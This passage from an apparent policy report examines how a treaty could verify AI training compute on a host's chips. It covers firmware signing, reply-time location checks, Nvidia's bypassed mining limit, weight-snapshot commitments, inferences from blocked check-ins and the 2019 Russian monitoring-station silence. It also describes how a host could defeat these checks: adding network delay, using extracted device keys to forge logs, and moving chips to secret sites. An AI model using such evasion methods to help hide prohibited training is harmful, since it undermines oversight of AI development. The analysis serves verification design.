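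The verifier could refuse to rely on the company's measurements. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides might instead create them together, by simulating an honest start-up on a system that keeps the host's code private. The designer would also have to lose its authority to sign updates. Neither step protects against a backdoor that a designer working for the host could have hidden in the hardware, so inspectors would have to check both the disclosed design and the finished chips.

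A foreign signing key is better for the verifier, but it gives the host its best argument for refusing updates. The manufacturer's home government may be the host's main rival, and a company that can sign a repair can also sign firmware that spies on the chips or disables them. Petrie suggests that licences require signatures from several regulators. If a treaty applied that rule to firmware and made the host one of the signatories, the host could reject a malicious update, but it could also keep version 6 off every chip by withholding its signature.

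### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to restrict what owners do with its chips. In early 2021 its graphics cards were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid them for doing large numbers of calculations. In February Nvidia introduced a limit that halved the Ethereum mining speed of its new RTX 3060 card (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). The company had said that a secure handshake between the card's chip, firmware and driver (the software through which a computer uses the card) would keep owners from removing the limit. According to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*, it had also ruled out a return to older drivers.

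The limit held for about three weeks. On 16 March, PCGamesN's *Nvidia admits it accidentally unlocked the RTX 3060 for crypto miners* (2021) reported that an official test version of the driver had removed it, "with no hacking required". TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?* quoted Nvidia's explanation that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". Nvidia withdrew the driver but could not make owners give up the copies they had already downloaded. The flawed version 5 posed a similar problem, because its manufacturer had also released it.

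Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* recounts that Nvidia revised the limit and, on 18 May 2021, announced a wider range of cards with it. That August the mining software company NiceHash announced that it could reach 70% of full speed, recovering two-fifths of the speed the limit had removed. On 8 May 2022 TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022) reported full speed on all the limited cards except two models, and said that outside testers had confirmed it. The revised limit had therefore lasted just under a year, and had been weakened for much of that time. The two remaining models had a third version of the limit, and by 19 May NiceHash claimed 90% of full speed on those too, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

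In 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ also broke into Nvidia itself and claimed to have taken more than a terabyte of data. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked* reports that the group offered "full LHR V2" for sale, apparently a way round the second version of the limit. The offer may have been a bluff, but the group did release a file of password hashes for all of Nvidia's employees. A state trying to steal a signing key would have more resources than Lapsus$ and no reason to publicize the theft.

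The mining limit is weak evidence about how long a restriction on data-centre chips would last. Miners had far less money than a state, so a state would presumably have defeated the same protection sooner. But Nvidia's task was also difficult, because the cards had to slow down for mining and run games at full speed. Petrie thinks a mechanism that only switches a chip on or off would probably be simpler, because it need not tell one kind of work from another. A treaty that banned some training runs but allowed other work would again require a mechanism that could tell them apart.

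Miners also had an easier task than a host state would. A miner could profit from a single card and had nothing to hide, whereas a state training a large model needs thousands of chips working together and may want to hide this from inspectors. The low cost per chip is more likely to apply to a state too, since NiceHash could give every owner the same download.

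## What does a location check prove when the host controls the network?

Most of what a chip reports about itself is only as reliable as its firmware and device key. A location check times the chip's signed reply to a nonce, so it also relies on the speed at which signals travel, which no host can change.

Brass and Aarne set out this method for AI chips in 2024, in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Much of the work on it concerns smuggling, so a smuggling case is the easiest place to start. Suppose the United States has allowed a company to buy chips for a data centre in Singapore, and wants to know whether they have gone to Shenzhen instead. (The worry is realistic. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a market in Shenzhen where vendors openly sell H100s, despite the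 export controls on them.)

### From a reply time to a distance

Let T be the time between the server sending the nonce and receiving the reply, v the highest speed at which the signal could have travelled, and d the distance to the chip. The signal has to go there and back, so it covers at least 2d. In the time T it can cover at most vT. Therefore

d ≤ vT / 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a round trip through fibre is at least 5,200 km and takes at least 26 milliseconds.

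A verifier who does not know how the chip is connected should use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km a second, rather than the speed in fibre. Radio signals in air travel nearly that fast, and a smuggler could use microwave relays or satellites for part of the route. At the vacuum speed, the round trip to Shenzhen takes just over 17 milliseconds. No signal can travel faster, so a reply within 17 milliseconds rules out Shenzhen whatever equipment the smuggler uses.

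| Reply time at the Singapore server | Farthest the chip can be, through fibre | Farthest at the speed of light in a vacuum | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km | No |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | No |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only over a link faster than fibre |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km | Yes |

A reply after 40 milliseconds proves very little. The chip could be in Shenzhen, or it could be down the road from the server on a congested line, because cables rarely run straight and routers hold messages in queues. The chip also needs time to compute its signature, and every millisecond this takes adds 150 km to the strict limit. If signing took a hypothetical four milliseconds, the check could only place a chip in the next room within 600 km. The verifier can subtract the shortest time in which that model of chip can sign, but it should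 measure this on its own chips rather than accept the operator's figure.

Ruling out Shenzhen is also easier than ruling out China. Sanya, on Hainan island, is only about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a verifier needs a reply within about 13 milliseconds to rule it out.

What a location check can prove depends heavily on where the server is. IAPS uses Japan and China as a case study. Fukuoka, in western Japan, is about 880 km from both Tokyo and Shanghai, which are about 1,760 km apart. Suppose a chip is in Fukuoka, the only server is in Tokyo, and the fibre between them is 1.4 times as long as the straight line. The reply takes at least 12.3 milliseconds, which places the chip within about 1,850 km of Tokyo at the strict limit, the speed of light in a vacuum. Shanghai is within that distance, so the check cannot rule it out even when the owner is honest. A server in Fukuoka could rule out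 Shanghai with any reply faster than 5.8 milliseconds.

### What the host can do with delay

A host that controls the network can delay a message, send it by a longer route or drop it, but cannot make it travel faster than light. The host can therefore make an intact chip look farther from a server than it is, but not nearer than the speed of light allows.

Suppose the chip is in Shenzhen and the smuggler sets up an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer for it. The computer receives the nonce almost at once but cannot sign it, because the key is in Shenzhen. It has to forward the nonce and wait at least 17 milliseconds for the signature to come back. The check works only if the nonce is unpredictable, because a smuggler who could guess it could have the chip sign it in advance and store the signature in Singapore.

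An internet address is weaker evidence of location than reply time, because a proxy can change the apparent address but cannot shorten the reply time. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips at addresses that location databases place in China. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), Lava warned that a proxy or tunnel could be routing traffic through China while the hardware was somewhere else. A proxy could also make a chip in China appear to be in Singapore. Satellite navigation is not an easy alternative. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an attacker can deceive a GPS receiver with false signals, although services that authenticate their signals may resist this better. In a data centre, the host would also control the antenna.

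A treaty inspectorate has a slightly different question from an export authority. It wants to know whether the listed chips are still at the government's declared data centre. A cheating host may therefore want its chips to appear farther from the inspectorate's server than they are. If the inspectorate's only server is 1,000 km from the declared data centre and 300 km from a secret one, the host can move chips to the secret site and delay each reply so that it arrives at the usual time.

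The inspectorate can make this much harder by placing servers on several sides of the declared site. Any other site is then farther from at least one of them, and the host cannot hide the extra distance by adding delay. It might still hide some of it by improving the connection. If the fibre from the declared site takes a winding route and the host lays a straighter line from the secret site, the reply time can stay the same despite the longer distance. An unchanged reply time therefore proves only that the chip is no farther from the server than a signal could travel and return in that time, which may leave room for a move of hundreds of kilometres.

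The servers have to be out of the host's reach. A server close to the data centre gives the tightest limit, but it would be on the host's territory, and a host that secretly moved it could make every measurement wrong. The inspectorate might keep a server in a friendly embassy. If it can use only servers across the border, its limits will be looser, especially for a data centre deep inside a large country.

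O'Gara and colleagues describe locating a chip by converting each delay into a likely distance and triangulating. They cite a method by Kohls and Diaz (2022) that searches for the place that best fits all the distances. This gives a more precise answer than using each delay only to set a maximum distance, but a host can shift the answer by delaying its replies to some servers but not others. With maximum distances, extra delay enlarges the area where the chip might be, and that area always includes the true location.

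A host can also refuse cooperation less visibly, by delaying replies. If it adds 50 milliseconds to every reply, the distance limit grows by 7,500 km and the check rules out hardly anywhere of interest, even though every report still arrives with a valid signature. The host can blame congestion, but probably not for long, because congestion varies. An inspectorate that sends a thousand nonces and uses only the fastest reply should be able to avoid it. If even the fastest reply is 50 milliseconds late, the inspectorate has good reason to be suspicious but still doesn't know where the chip is.

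### If the key has left the chip

A location check is reliable only if no one has copied the device key out of the chip. An engineer who has copied it to a laptop can leave the laptop in Singapore and run the chip in Shenzhen. The server will then accurately measure the distance to the laptop, but learn nothing about where the chip is.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel respond to this weakness by proposing to identify each chip by its hardware fingerprint instead of the key. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of AI accelerator that Nvidia makes.) The fingerprint comes from microscopic differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model. In small tests, their prototype recognised chips it had already fingerprinted with up to 100% accuracy. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) mentions an experiment that used such differences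 to produce unique identifiers for Nvidia's H200.

A fingerprint is harder to copy to a laptop than a key, which is a short number. But "up to 100%" describes the best result of a small test, and an inspectorate would have to tell 100,000 chips apart for years while the host could study every one. If the host could record a chip's behaviour and imitate it in software, the fingerprint would be no better than a key. Fingerprints that take long to produce also make location less precise. If a chip needs a tenth of a second to produce its fingerprint, give or take 5%, the variation of five milliseconds either way corresponds to 750 km on the strict limit. Such a fingerprint identifies the chip but locates it only roughly.

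### Trials and precision

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a trial of the distance limit on a rented cloud GPU. The experimenters timed messages between the rented machine and probes with registered locations, then drew a circle around each probe at the strict limit. They checked whether the machine's true location and 11 decoy data-centre locations around the world fell within the area where the circles overlapped. The timings ruled out nine of the decoys, leaving the true site and two decoys as possible locations.

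Of the 169 probes that responded, one recorded a reply in under a millisecond, which is physically impossible from its distant registered location, so that location was wrong. This one error could have excluded the true site if the experimenters had required all the circles to overlap. They instead used a calculation that keeps the largest set of mutually consistent measurements and discards the rest. An inspectorate with its own servers would have fewer such errors because it would know the servers' locations. But nobody in the trial was trying to deceive the experimenters, so the trial is evidence about the geometry, not about how the check performs when a host interferes.

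Developers have also demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100s, the kind of chip that matters for a treaty, according to Dorsey (2026) in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips. These examples suggest that the engineering is manageable, but Google owns the chips and runs the data centres, so it does not have to worry about a hostile owner.

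An unsigned memo that shares its title with the IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven professors and cites a median error of less than 100 km from Kohls's 2022 work. That work concerned networked computers in general, not AI chips. El Español reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks a location verification system could hardly place a chip more precisely than about 20 km, even in the best conditions. Light in fibre travels 20 km and back in a fifth of a millisecond, so very small irregularities in the network matter at that scale.

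A location check with an error of 20 km can still tell Singapore from Shenzhen. The error matters more for a treaty, because a host could move 10,000 chips from the declared data centre to a warehouse across the same city, keep them connected, and pass every check.

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen studied location checks for CSET as a way to enforce export controls. They concluded that the two best methods were timing replies and physical inspection, that timing was the more cost-effective, and that the most effective system would probably combine it with a small number of inspections. The two methods fail in different ways. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that US prosecutors allege one smuggling scheme used replica servers to fool inspectors. A replica with no genuine chip inside could not have signed a nonce,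 so it would have failed a timing check. Inspectors can count chips sitting in a crate, which are unpowered and cannot reply to a timing check. The combination suits export controls better than a treaty with an unwilling host, since a government that blocks messages can also refuse entry to inspectors.

### What a correct location leaves out

A chip that is switched off, in storage or disconnected from the internet cannot respond to a location check, as El Español notes in an article drawing on *IEEE Spectrum*. A missing response can therefore have many causes, and the verifier needs other evidence to tell which one applies.

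A chip may also move between checks. If it answers from Singapore at noon and again at one o'clock, it cannot have been in Shenzhen in between, because the flight takes about four hours. Less frequent checks give less assurance. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, could periodically ask exporters or owners to start a check with the nearest server. If BIS asked once a quarter and let the owner choose the day, the chips could spend most of the quarter elsewhere. The same paper predicts that manufacturers will add the feature to existing chips through a firmware update, which an owner can decline.

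A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Two customers can rent machines in the same building, and a company in China can rent chips in Malaysia without importing any. The US Commerce Department responded with rules on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*, exporters need a licence to send advanced accelerators to any data centre that serves countries barred from buying them. A location check can confirm that the data centre has the chips, but someone still has to find out whom it serves.

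For a treaty that caps training runs, how the chips are used matters more than where they are. The government in the running example could carry out a prohibited run in its declared data centre while all 100,000 chips answered promptly from the right place. A location check can still make it harder to build a secret data centre out of listed chips, because chips that moved far enough would either fail the check or stop answering.

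### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated a location check for its chips and would offer it as optional software. An Nvidia official said the software would use the chips' confidential-computing functions and estimate location from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs. It was to appear first on Blackwell chips.

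The service became generally available in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that it is free to owners of the data-centre GPUs it supports. The title of NVIDIA's launch post (2026) describes it as a tool for "real-time GPU fleet visibility and optimization", and most customers probably use it for that. Operators can use it to find idle machines and overheating racks.

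In early November Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol in the service to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, a status that brings Nvidia's endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. The service remained voluntary elsewhere. On 30 November Nvidia announced a wider requirement for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* quotes Jensen Huang, the chief executive, as saying in the announcement that "we are expanding our compliance programs and safeguards". Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

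Nvidia says the service covers about 100,000 GPUs. That is about a fortieth of the estimated four million it shipped in 2023 alone. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) rightly notes that the number indicates how widely customers have adopted the tool, not how well it catches diverted chips. Owners of smuggled chips have good reason not to install it.

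Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify locations in audits. In the check described above, the verifier's server measures the delay. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), relaying The Register, describes software on the customer's machines that collects readings such as power use, temperature and network delay, which the chip's built-in certificate authenticates on their way to Nvidia. If the customer's machine measures the delay, a dishonest customer might alter the figure before the chip signs it, making a chip in Shenzhen seem as close to the server as they liked. The signature would show which chip had signed the figure, but not that the figure was true. Nvidia can avoid this problem by timing a signed reply at its own servers, and it may well do so.

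The evidence reaches BIS through operators, who use Fleet Intelligence to show what equipment they have and where it is. Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who runs the software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A treaty inspectorate would need its own right to the data or its own servers.

An operator that declines Fleet Intelligence keeps full use of its chips, because the software cannot disable a GPU or change its behaviour. When the scheme was still wholly optional, Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling, since operators could stay out. A neocloud that refuses now might lose its partner status or its place in the queue for new chips, though Nvidia has announced neither a starting date nor any penalties.

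Once a government has the 100,000 chips it wants for a training run, the threat of losing future supply does little to deter it from ordering its cloud companies to remove the software. The chips would keep working at full speed, and Nvidia's records would show only where they were when the software last reported.

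## What evidence remains after the host blocks check-ins?

Suppose the government blocks every message from the data centre at 2:40 one afternoon, 40 minutes after the last hourly reports went out. The inspectorate already holds signed reports for the time up to 2:00. The chips may have kept records of the next 40 minutes, but those records are still in the building. For the time after 2:40, the inspectorate's only evidence is the missing reports and whatever it can learn without the chips.

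A record protects the verifier only once it leaves the host's control, which may be long after the chip makes it. With hourly check-ins, the 40 minutes hardly matter, because the data centre performs only 1.4 × 10²³ operations an hour at the working rate assumed earlier. If check-ins are weekly, the undelivered records could cover 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the European Union's threshold.

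### Records from before the cut

A signed usage total shows how much a chip computed but not what it was working on. Showing the work itself is awkward, because a company won't want to hand over its model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a usage log that leaves the weights with their owner:

1. At a random moment, the firmware briefly freezes the chip.
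2. The chip copies the part of the model's weights in its memory to storage that the host controls.
3. The firmware computes a hash of that copy.
4. The chip either keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.

Chips have to take snapshots of their weights at random times, because a host that knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. In Shavit's example, each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, so the data centre's 100,000 chips would take 10,000 a day.

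The hash is a commitment, a short fingerprint of a record that the host hands over early so that later changes to the record can be detected. Suppose chip 48,213 takes a snapshot of the weights it holds on 3 March and sends the hash, h, abroad. In December, after blocking check-ins, the government says that the chip spent March forecasting the weather. To support this, it would need to produce a weather model's weights with the hash h. Finding a second input that gives the same hash is impractical, so the only matching weights the government could produce are the real ones.

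If the host hands over nothing, the inspectorate learns nothing about the model. It has only a hash, a few dozen characters computed from the model's millions or billions of weights, and it cannot recover the weights from the hash. It can only use the hash to check a file it gets from another source. If a defector brought out the right weights file, the inspectorate could hash it, and a match would show that the chip had held exactly those weights, provided nobody had stolen the chip's key.

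Even the real weights would not be enough to verify a large training run, because each chip holds only a fragment of the model. Shavit therefore also requires the host to keep a "training transcript" of the data, settings and intermediate weights, and to give the verifier a hash of it. The verifier would then need the host's help to check that the transcript produces the logged weights.

The choice in step 4 becomes important when the host leaves. Shavit offers on-chip storage for data centres that have no outside connection. The hashes then stay in the building until somebody inspects the chips, so if the last inspection was in January and the cut comes in May, the verifier has no commitments for the four months between. If the chips send their hashes abroad, the verifier has nearly all of them. (In that version the chip also waits for the server's acknowledgement before it resumes work,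 so blocking the messages would eventually halt it, like a licence that lapses.)

The workload certificates of Baker and colleagues, which link a model to its code and data, also remain useful after the host blocks check-ins if they are already abroad. But if a certificate identifies the code and data only by their hashes, the verifier still needs the originals to learn what the code and data were.

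Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes taking the commitments from outside the chips. Simple devices called network taps would hash the traffic on the cables that connect the AI servers to the outside world. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and the host would keep the traffic. The verifier could later pick hashes at random and require the host to feed the matching traffic into a sealed computing environment inside the data centre. That environment would rerun the work and report whether the work complied. If the host could not produce the matching traffic, it would fail outright. If the rerun gave a different result, the two sides would investigate, because a technical fault could explain the difference.

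These commitments don't depend on a device key that the host might have extracted. But the sealed environment is on the host's territory, and a host that has stopped cooperating will not feed anything into it.

Refusal therefore also makes some older evidence less useful. Signed totals and the results of finished audits remain readable, but a commitment that nobody has opened proves little more than that a record was made. Cankaya sees an advantage in auditing old records years later, when better software may catch tricks that today's would miss. That is a good reason to keep the records, but not to delay the first audit. If 3,200 chips were working on a prohibited run, they would produce 320 snapshots a day at Shavit's rate, and an inspectorate that promptly opened one in a hundred would see about three a day. An inspectorate that planned to open them all the following year might see none,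 because the host could have stopped cooperating by then.

Opened records can also show how close a training run was to a legal limit. Suppose an audit finds that the host has used 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model, under a cap of 10²⁵. The run is legal when the check-ins stop, but the host could pass the cap in 14 hours by using the whole data centre. The inspectorate would have much less time to investigate than if the chips had been running weather forecasts.

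### What silence shows

Silence should make the inspectorate more suspicious, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. Suppose, for illustration, that the inspectorate put the chance of a violation at 2% before the check-ins stopped, and that a violating host would have a 90% chance of going silent for three days, compared with 1% for a compliant host.

Of 10,000 hosts in this position, 200 would be violating the treaty and 180 of those would go silent. Of the 9,800 compliant hosts, 98 would go silent. Violators would therefore make up 180 of the 278 silent hosts, or about 65%.

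Three days without a message raises the probability of a violation from 2% to 65%. That increase justifies urgent questions, but an inspectorate that imposed sanctions every time this happened would punish an innocent host in about one case out of three.

The result depends heavily on the two probabilities of silence. The inspectorate could estimate the 1% for compliant hosts from a few years of ordinary outages, but nobody has comparable records for the 90% for violators. That figure also depends on how secure the chips are, since a host that can forge reports has little reason to stop sending them. If only 30% of violators went silent, the result would fall to 38%. If the figure for compliant hosts were 5%, perhaps because governments disconnected data centres during military crises, the result would fall to 27% even with violators still at 90%.

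Suppose a second data centre in the same country goes silent on the same day. The first silence multiplied the odds of a violation by 90, because silence is 90 times as likely from a violator as from a compliant host. That brought the probability of a violation to 65%, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. If the second silence is independent evidence of the same strength, it multiplies the odds by 90 again, to about 165 to 1. That is a probability of 99.4%, and an inspectorate might well act on it.

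But the calculation assumes that sites in a compliant country go silent independently. If both sites use the same undersea cable, one cut could silence them both. Suppose that when the first site fails innocently, the second fails with it half the time. The probability of a violation after both silences is then 77%. If the sites always fail together, it is 62%, slightly less than after the first silence alone, because in the example a violator would leave the second site connected one time in ten.

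A government order could also silence many sites at once. A state that fears a cyberattack might disconnect all its data centres, and the inspectorate would then learn hardly more from ten silent sites than from one. Evidence of an order would rule out a broken cable as the cause, but it would not show that anyone was training a prohibited model.

### The silent stations of August 2019

On 8 August 2019, an explosion near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of the state nuclear company Rosatom. Over the next five days, most of the Russian stations that sample the air for radioactive particles stopped sending data abroad.

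The stations are part of the network that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) uses to look for signs of nuclear tests. The CTBTO funds the stations, but Russia's Defence Ministry runs them, according to DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (2019). Brumfiel (2019) reported for NPR in *Internationally Maintained Radiation Monitors Go Offline Following Russian Explosion* that it was up to Russia when the stations came back. The arrangement resembles that of a data centre under an AI treaty.

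Krzyzaniak (2019) gives the dates when five of the seven stations stopped transmitting. The University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)* gives the times when the radioactive cloud reached some of them in a CTBTO weather simulation.

| Station | Stopped sending | Simulated arrival of the cloud | Resumed sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August | 10 August | Still silent on 21 August |
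| Kirov | 10 August | 11 August | Still silent on 21 August |
| Zalesovo | 13 August | 13 August | Accounts differ |
| Peleduy | 13 August | – | By 20 August |
| Bilibino | 13 August | Outside the simulated area | By 20 August |

The stations at Dubna and Kirov sent no data for at least 11 days, and those at Peleduy and Bilibino for about a week. Lassina Zerbo, who headed the CTBTO, named Peleduy and Bilibino as the two that had resumed transmitting. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) instead counts the Altai region's station, Zalesovo, as one of the two.

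*Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that Russian officials first told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". But on 20 August the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that sending the data was "strictly voluntary" and that developing weapons was outside the CTBTO's mandate. A CTBTO spokesperson told ABC News that Russia was indeed not obliged to send the data. Several countries whose ratification the test-ban treaty requires had not ratified it, so it was not in force and even a deliberate shutdown would not have breached it.

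A deliberate shutdown seems much more likely than a fault, though nobody outside Russia has proved it. Pollack (2019), *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, describes a calculation by the scientist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, who found it extraordinarily unlikely that five stations would independently go quiet within days of each other. This is good evidence against five separate breakdowns, but Russia had mentioned the network, and one network fault could silence several stations. The better evidence is which stations went silent and when. Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo stopped at about the time the cloud was due, while the two stations that kept sending, at Ussuriysk and in Kamchatka, were not near its path. Bilibino fits this pattern less well because it is in the far east, a long way from the explosion.

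Russia probably had a reason unrelated to nuclear testing to hide the data. The mixture of radioactive isotopes (variants of chemical elements) in the air can show what kind of device released them, and Western analysts thought the device was an experimental nuclear-powered missile. The treaty bans nuclear test explosions, and the CTBTO never claimed that this was one. An inspectorate that treated the missing data as evidence of a secret nuclear test would have misidentified what Russia was hiding.

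Other sources supplied part of the missing information. One seismic station and three stations that detect very low-frequency sound recorded the explosion. Analysts at the Middlebury Institute, an American graduate school, used satellite images and ship-tracking data to show that a Rosatom vessel for nuclear cargo was nearby. On 26 August Russia's weather agency reported four isotopes that pointed to a nuclear reactor. In October a US official said that a nuclear reaction had occurred while the Russians were recovering a missile from the seabed. By then outsiders had a fair idea of what had happened, but Pollack notes that the four isotopes revealed little beyond the involvement of nuclear fission. If the silence was meant to protect the missile's design, it may have worked.

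The outside evidence may also have produced a false lead. *New data sheds further light on description of incidents reported in North-Russia*, published by NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that monitors for nuclear tests, describes signals of a second explosion two hours after the first. NORSAR later said the signals might have come from mining in Finland.

Jeffrey Lewis, a Middlebury arms control expert, was more hopeful. "Making guilty parties act guilty is an under-appreciated aspect of verification," he wrote, according to DW. The shutdown drew attention to the accident and led people to look for other evidence. Blocked check-ins could likewise prompt an AI inspectorate to investigate, but it would have less to look for, since a training run does not shake the ground or release isotopes.

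### Making refusal a breach

A treaty can spare inspectors from having to prove what missed check-ins mean. Baker and colleagues suggest either presuming that a host that refuses verification has broken the substantive rules, as they say happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or making refusal a procedural breach in its own right. Shavit makes a similar comparison with financial audits, where refusing to cooperate is itself an indication of guilt.

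A procedural breach, such as refusing inspections, is easier to establish than a breach of a treaty's limits. Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms* reports that the US State Department treated Russia's refusal of inspections and data updates as violations of New START, the treaty that limits the two countries' deployed nuclear warheads. Russia said it was still keeping to the limit of 1,550 warheads. The United States could call the refusal a violation without knowing whether Russia was within that limit, but doing so did not help it find out.

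The penalty for blocking check-ins also has to be close to the penalty for a prohibited training run. If a country would be fined for blocking check-ins for a month but would lose its chip supply for a prohibited run, a host that wants to do the run will block check-ins and pay the fine.

A strict rule creates a problem for honest hosts, because equipment fails. Cankaya points out that a verifier cannot tell from a failed check alone whether the cause was cheating, a cosmic ray or a bug in the checking software. A host that can always blame a malfunction has less to fear from getting caught, but false alarms will soon destroy the agreement if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation.

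The parties may disagree about whether anyone blocked the data. In 2020 a US government report accused China of "blocking the flow of data from the monitoring stations" on its territory that belong to the test-ban network, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*. The CTBTO's preparatory commission disputed the claim, as the association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* later noted. An AI inspectorate should therefore publish its record of which messages arrived and when, or at least share it with all parties as it goes along.

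Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn what its ordinary faults look like. The parties would also agree on a sequence of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a finding of error or malice. That is sensible, but a host can prevent the finding by denying the access that the later steps need. The treaty would have to specify what follows from such a refusal, and the obvious choice is to presume malice.

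Cankaya also wants an agreed limit on one kind of fault, because a dishonest verifier's device could leak a little secret information each time it failed on purpose. A treaty could set a similar limit on missed check-ins. That limit should depend on the size of the data centre and apply to the total length of all outages. A training run can save its weights, stop and resume later, so twelve six-hour outages are as useful to a cheating host as one three-day outage.

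An honest host can take steps that a dishonest one would rather avoid. It can show the verifier's engineers the broken cable, or keep a second connection over a different route. If both connections fail, an inspector could carry the nonces into the building on a memory stick and bring out the signed replies. The replies would arrive too late for a location check but would still show which firmware the chips were running. A treaty could require these steps within, say, 48 hours. A host that missed the deadline would have to explain both the outage and its failure to use the alternatives.

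### What a returning inspector could reconstruct

Russia's stations came back, and the Arms Control Association has since reported that all 32 of the country's monitoring facilities are complete. Peleduy and Bilibino began "backfilling" the data from the week when they sent nothing. Anne Pellegrino, another Middlebury expert, told DW that the stations had probably kept recording without passing the results on. AI chips could also keep recording while disconnected. Suppose the government restores the connection after 90 days and lets inspectors in.

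If each chip has a meter that only counts upwards, the inspector can subtract the last total before check-ins stopped from the first total after they resumed. If the host blames a 90-day power failure, the totals should have barely changed. If the combined total has risen by 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the data centre was working at full speed throughout.

The weight snapshots might show what the chips were working on, if the chips stored the snapshots' hashes internally. Suppose the host used the 90 days for a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the cap. At the working rate assumed earlier, this would take about 6,430 chips. Only snapshots from the second half of the run would be incriminating, since the host could say it stopped before the cap. Almost every chip in the run would have at least one such snapshot, and an inspector who examined 36 chips chosen at random would have a 90% chance of finding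 one. The inspector would then ask for the original weights and the transcript. If the host said it had lost them, the inspector would know only that the chips did something the host could not or would not account for.

All of this assumes that the host left the firmware, meters and keys alone for 90 days while nobody was checking. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, but thinks a later inspection could reveal the tampering, because most hardware attacks damage the chip. An attack through a software flaw might leave no mark. The inspector should also count the chips. If 6,430 are missing and the government reports a fire, the inspector will have no logs from those chips to examine.

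If each log entry includes the hash of the one before, nobody can delete an entry from the middle without breaking the chain, and the inspector can check that the chain continues from the last hash held abroad. But a host with the device key could write a new chain from that point, even producing all 90 days of entries on the afternoon before the inspectors arrived. During the gap the verifier sent no nonces and received no copies, so the dates in the log depend on the chip's clock and whoever controlled it.

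The inspector would need evidence from outside the chips to test such a log. Electricity records might show that a data centre was busy on days when it was logged as idle. Baker and colleagues also include staff interviews as a separate way to verify a treaty, although interviews are less useful if the staff lie well. A false log would have to match the power company's figures and the staff's recollections, which is harder than keeping the log internally consistent.

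Shavit points out that whoever trains a model can then copy its weights undetected. Even with a complete and accurate log, an inspector might prove that the host trained a prohibited model during the gap and watch the staff delete it from the data centre, but have no way to know how many copies were elsewhere.

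## Can chips be built to stop when their authorisation lapses?

An operating licence limits how long the chips can keep running once the government has blocked the check-ins, but it gives the inspectorate no new evidence about what they are doing in that time. A host that cuts the connection also cuts off its own supply of licences, so the data centre stops when the last one expires.

The inspectorate can at least calculate an upper limit on the hidden work. If nobody has broken the lock that enforces its licences, the chips cannot have performed more operations than the licences it signed allow.

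### The cycle of nonce, licence and countdown

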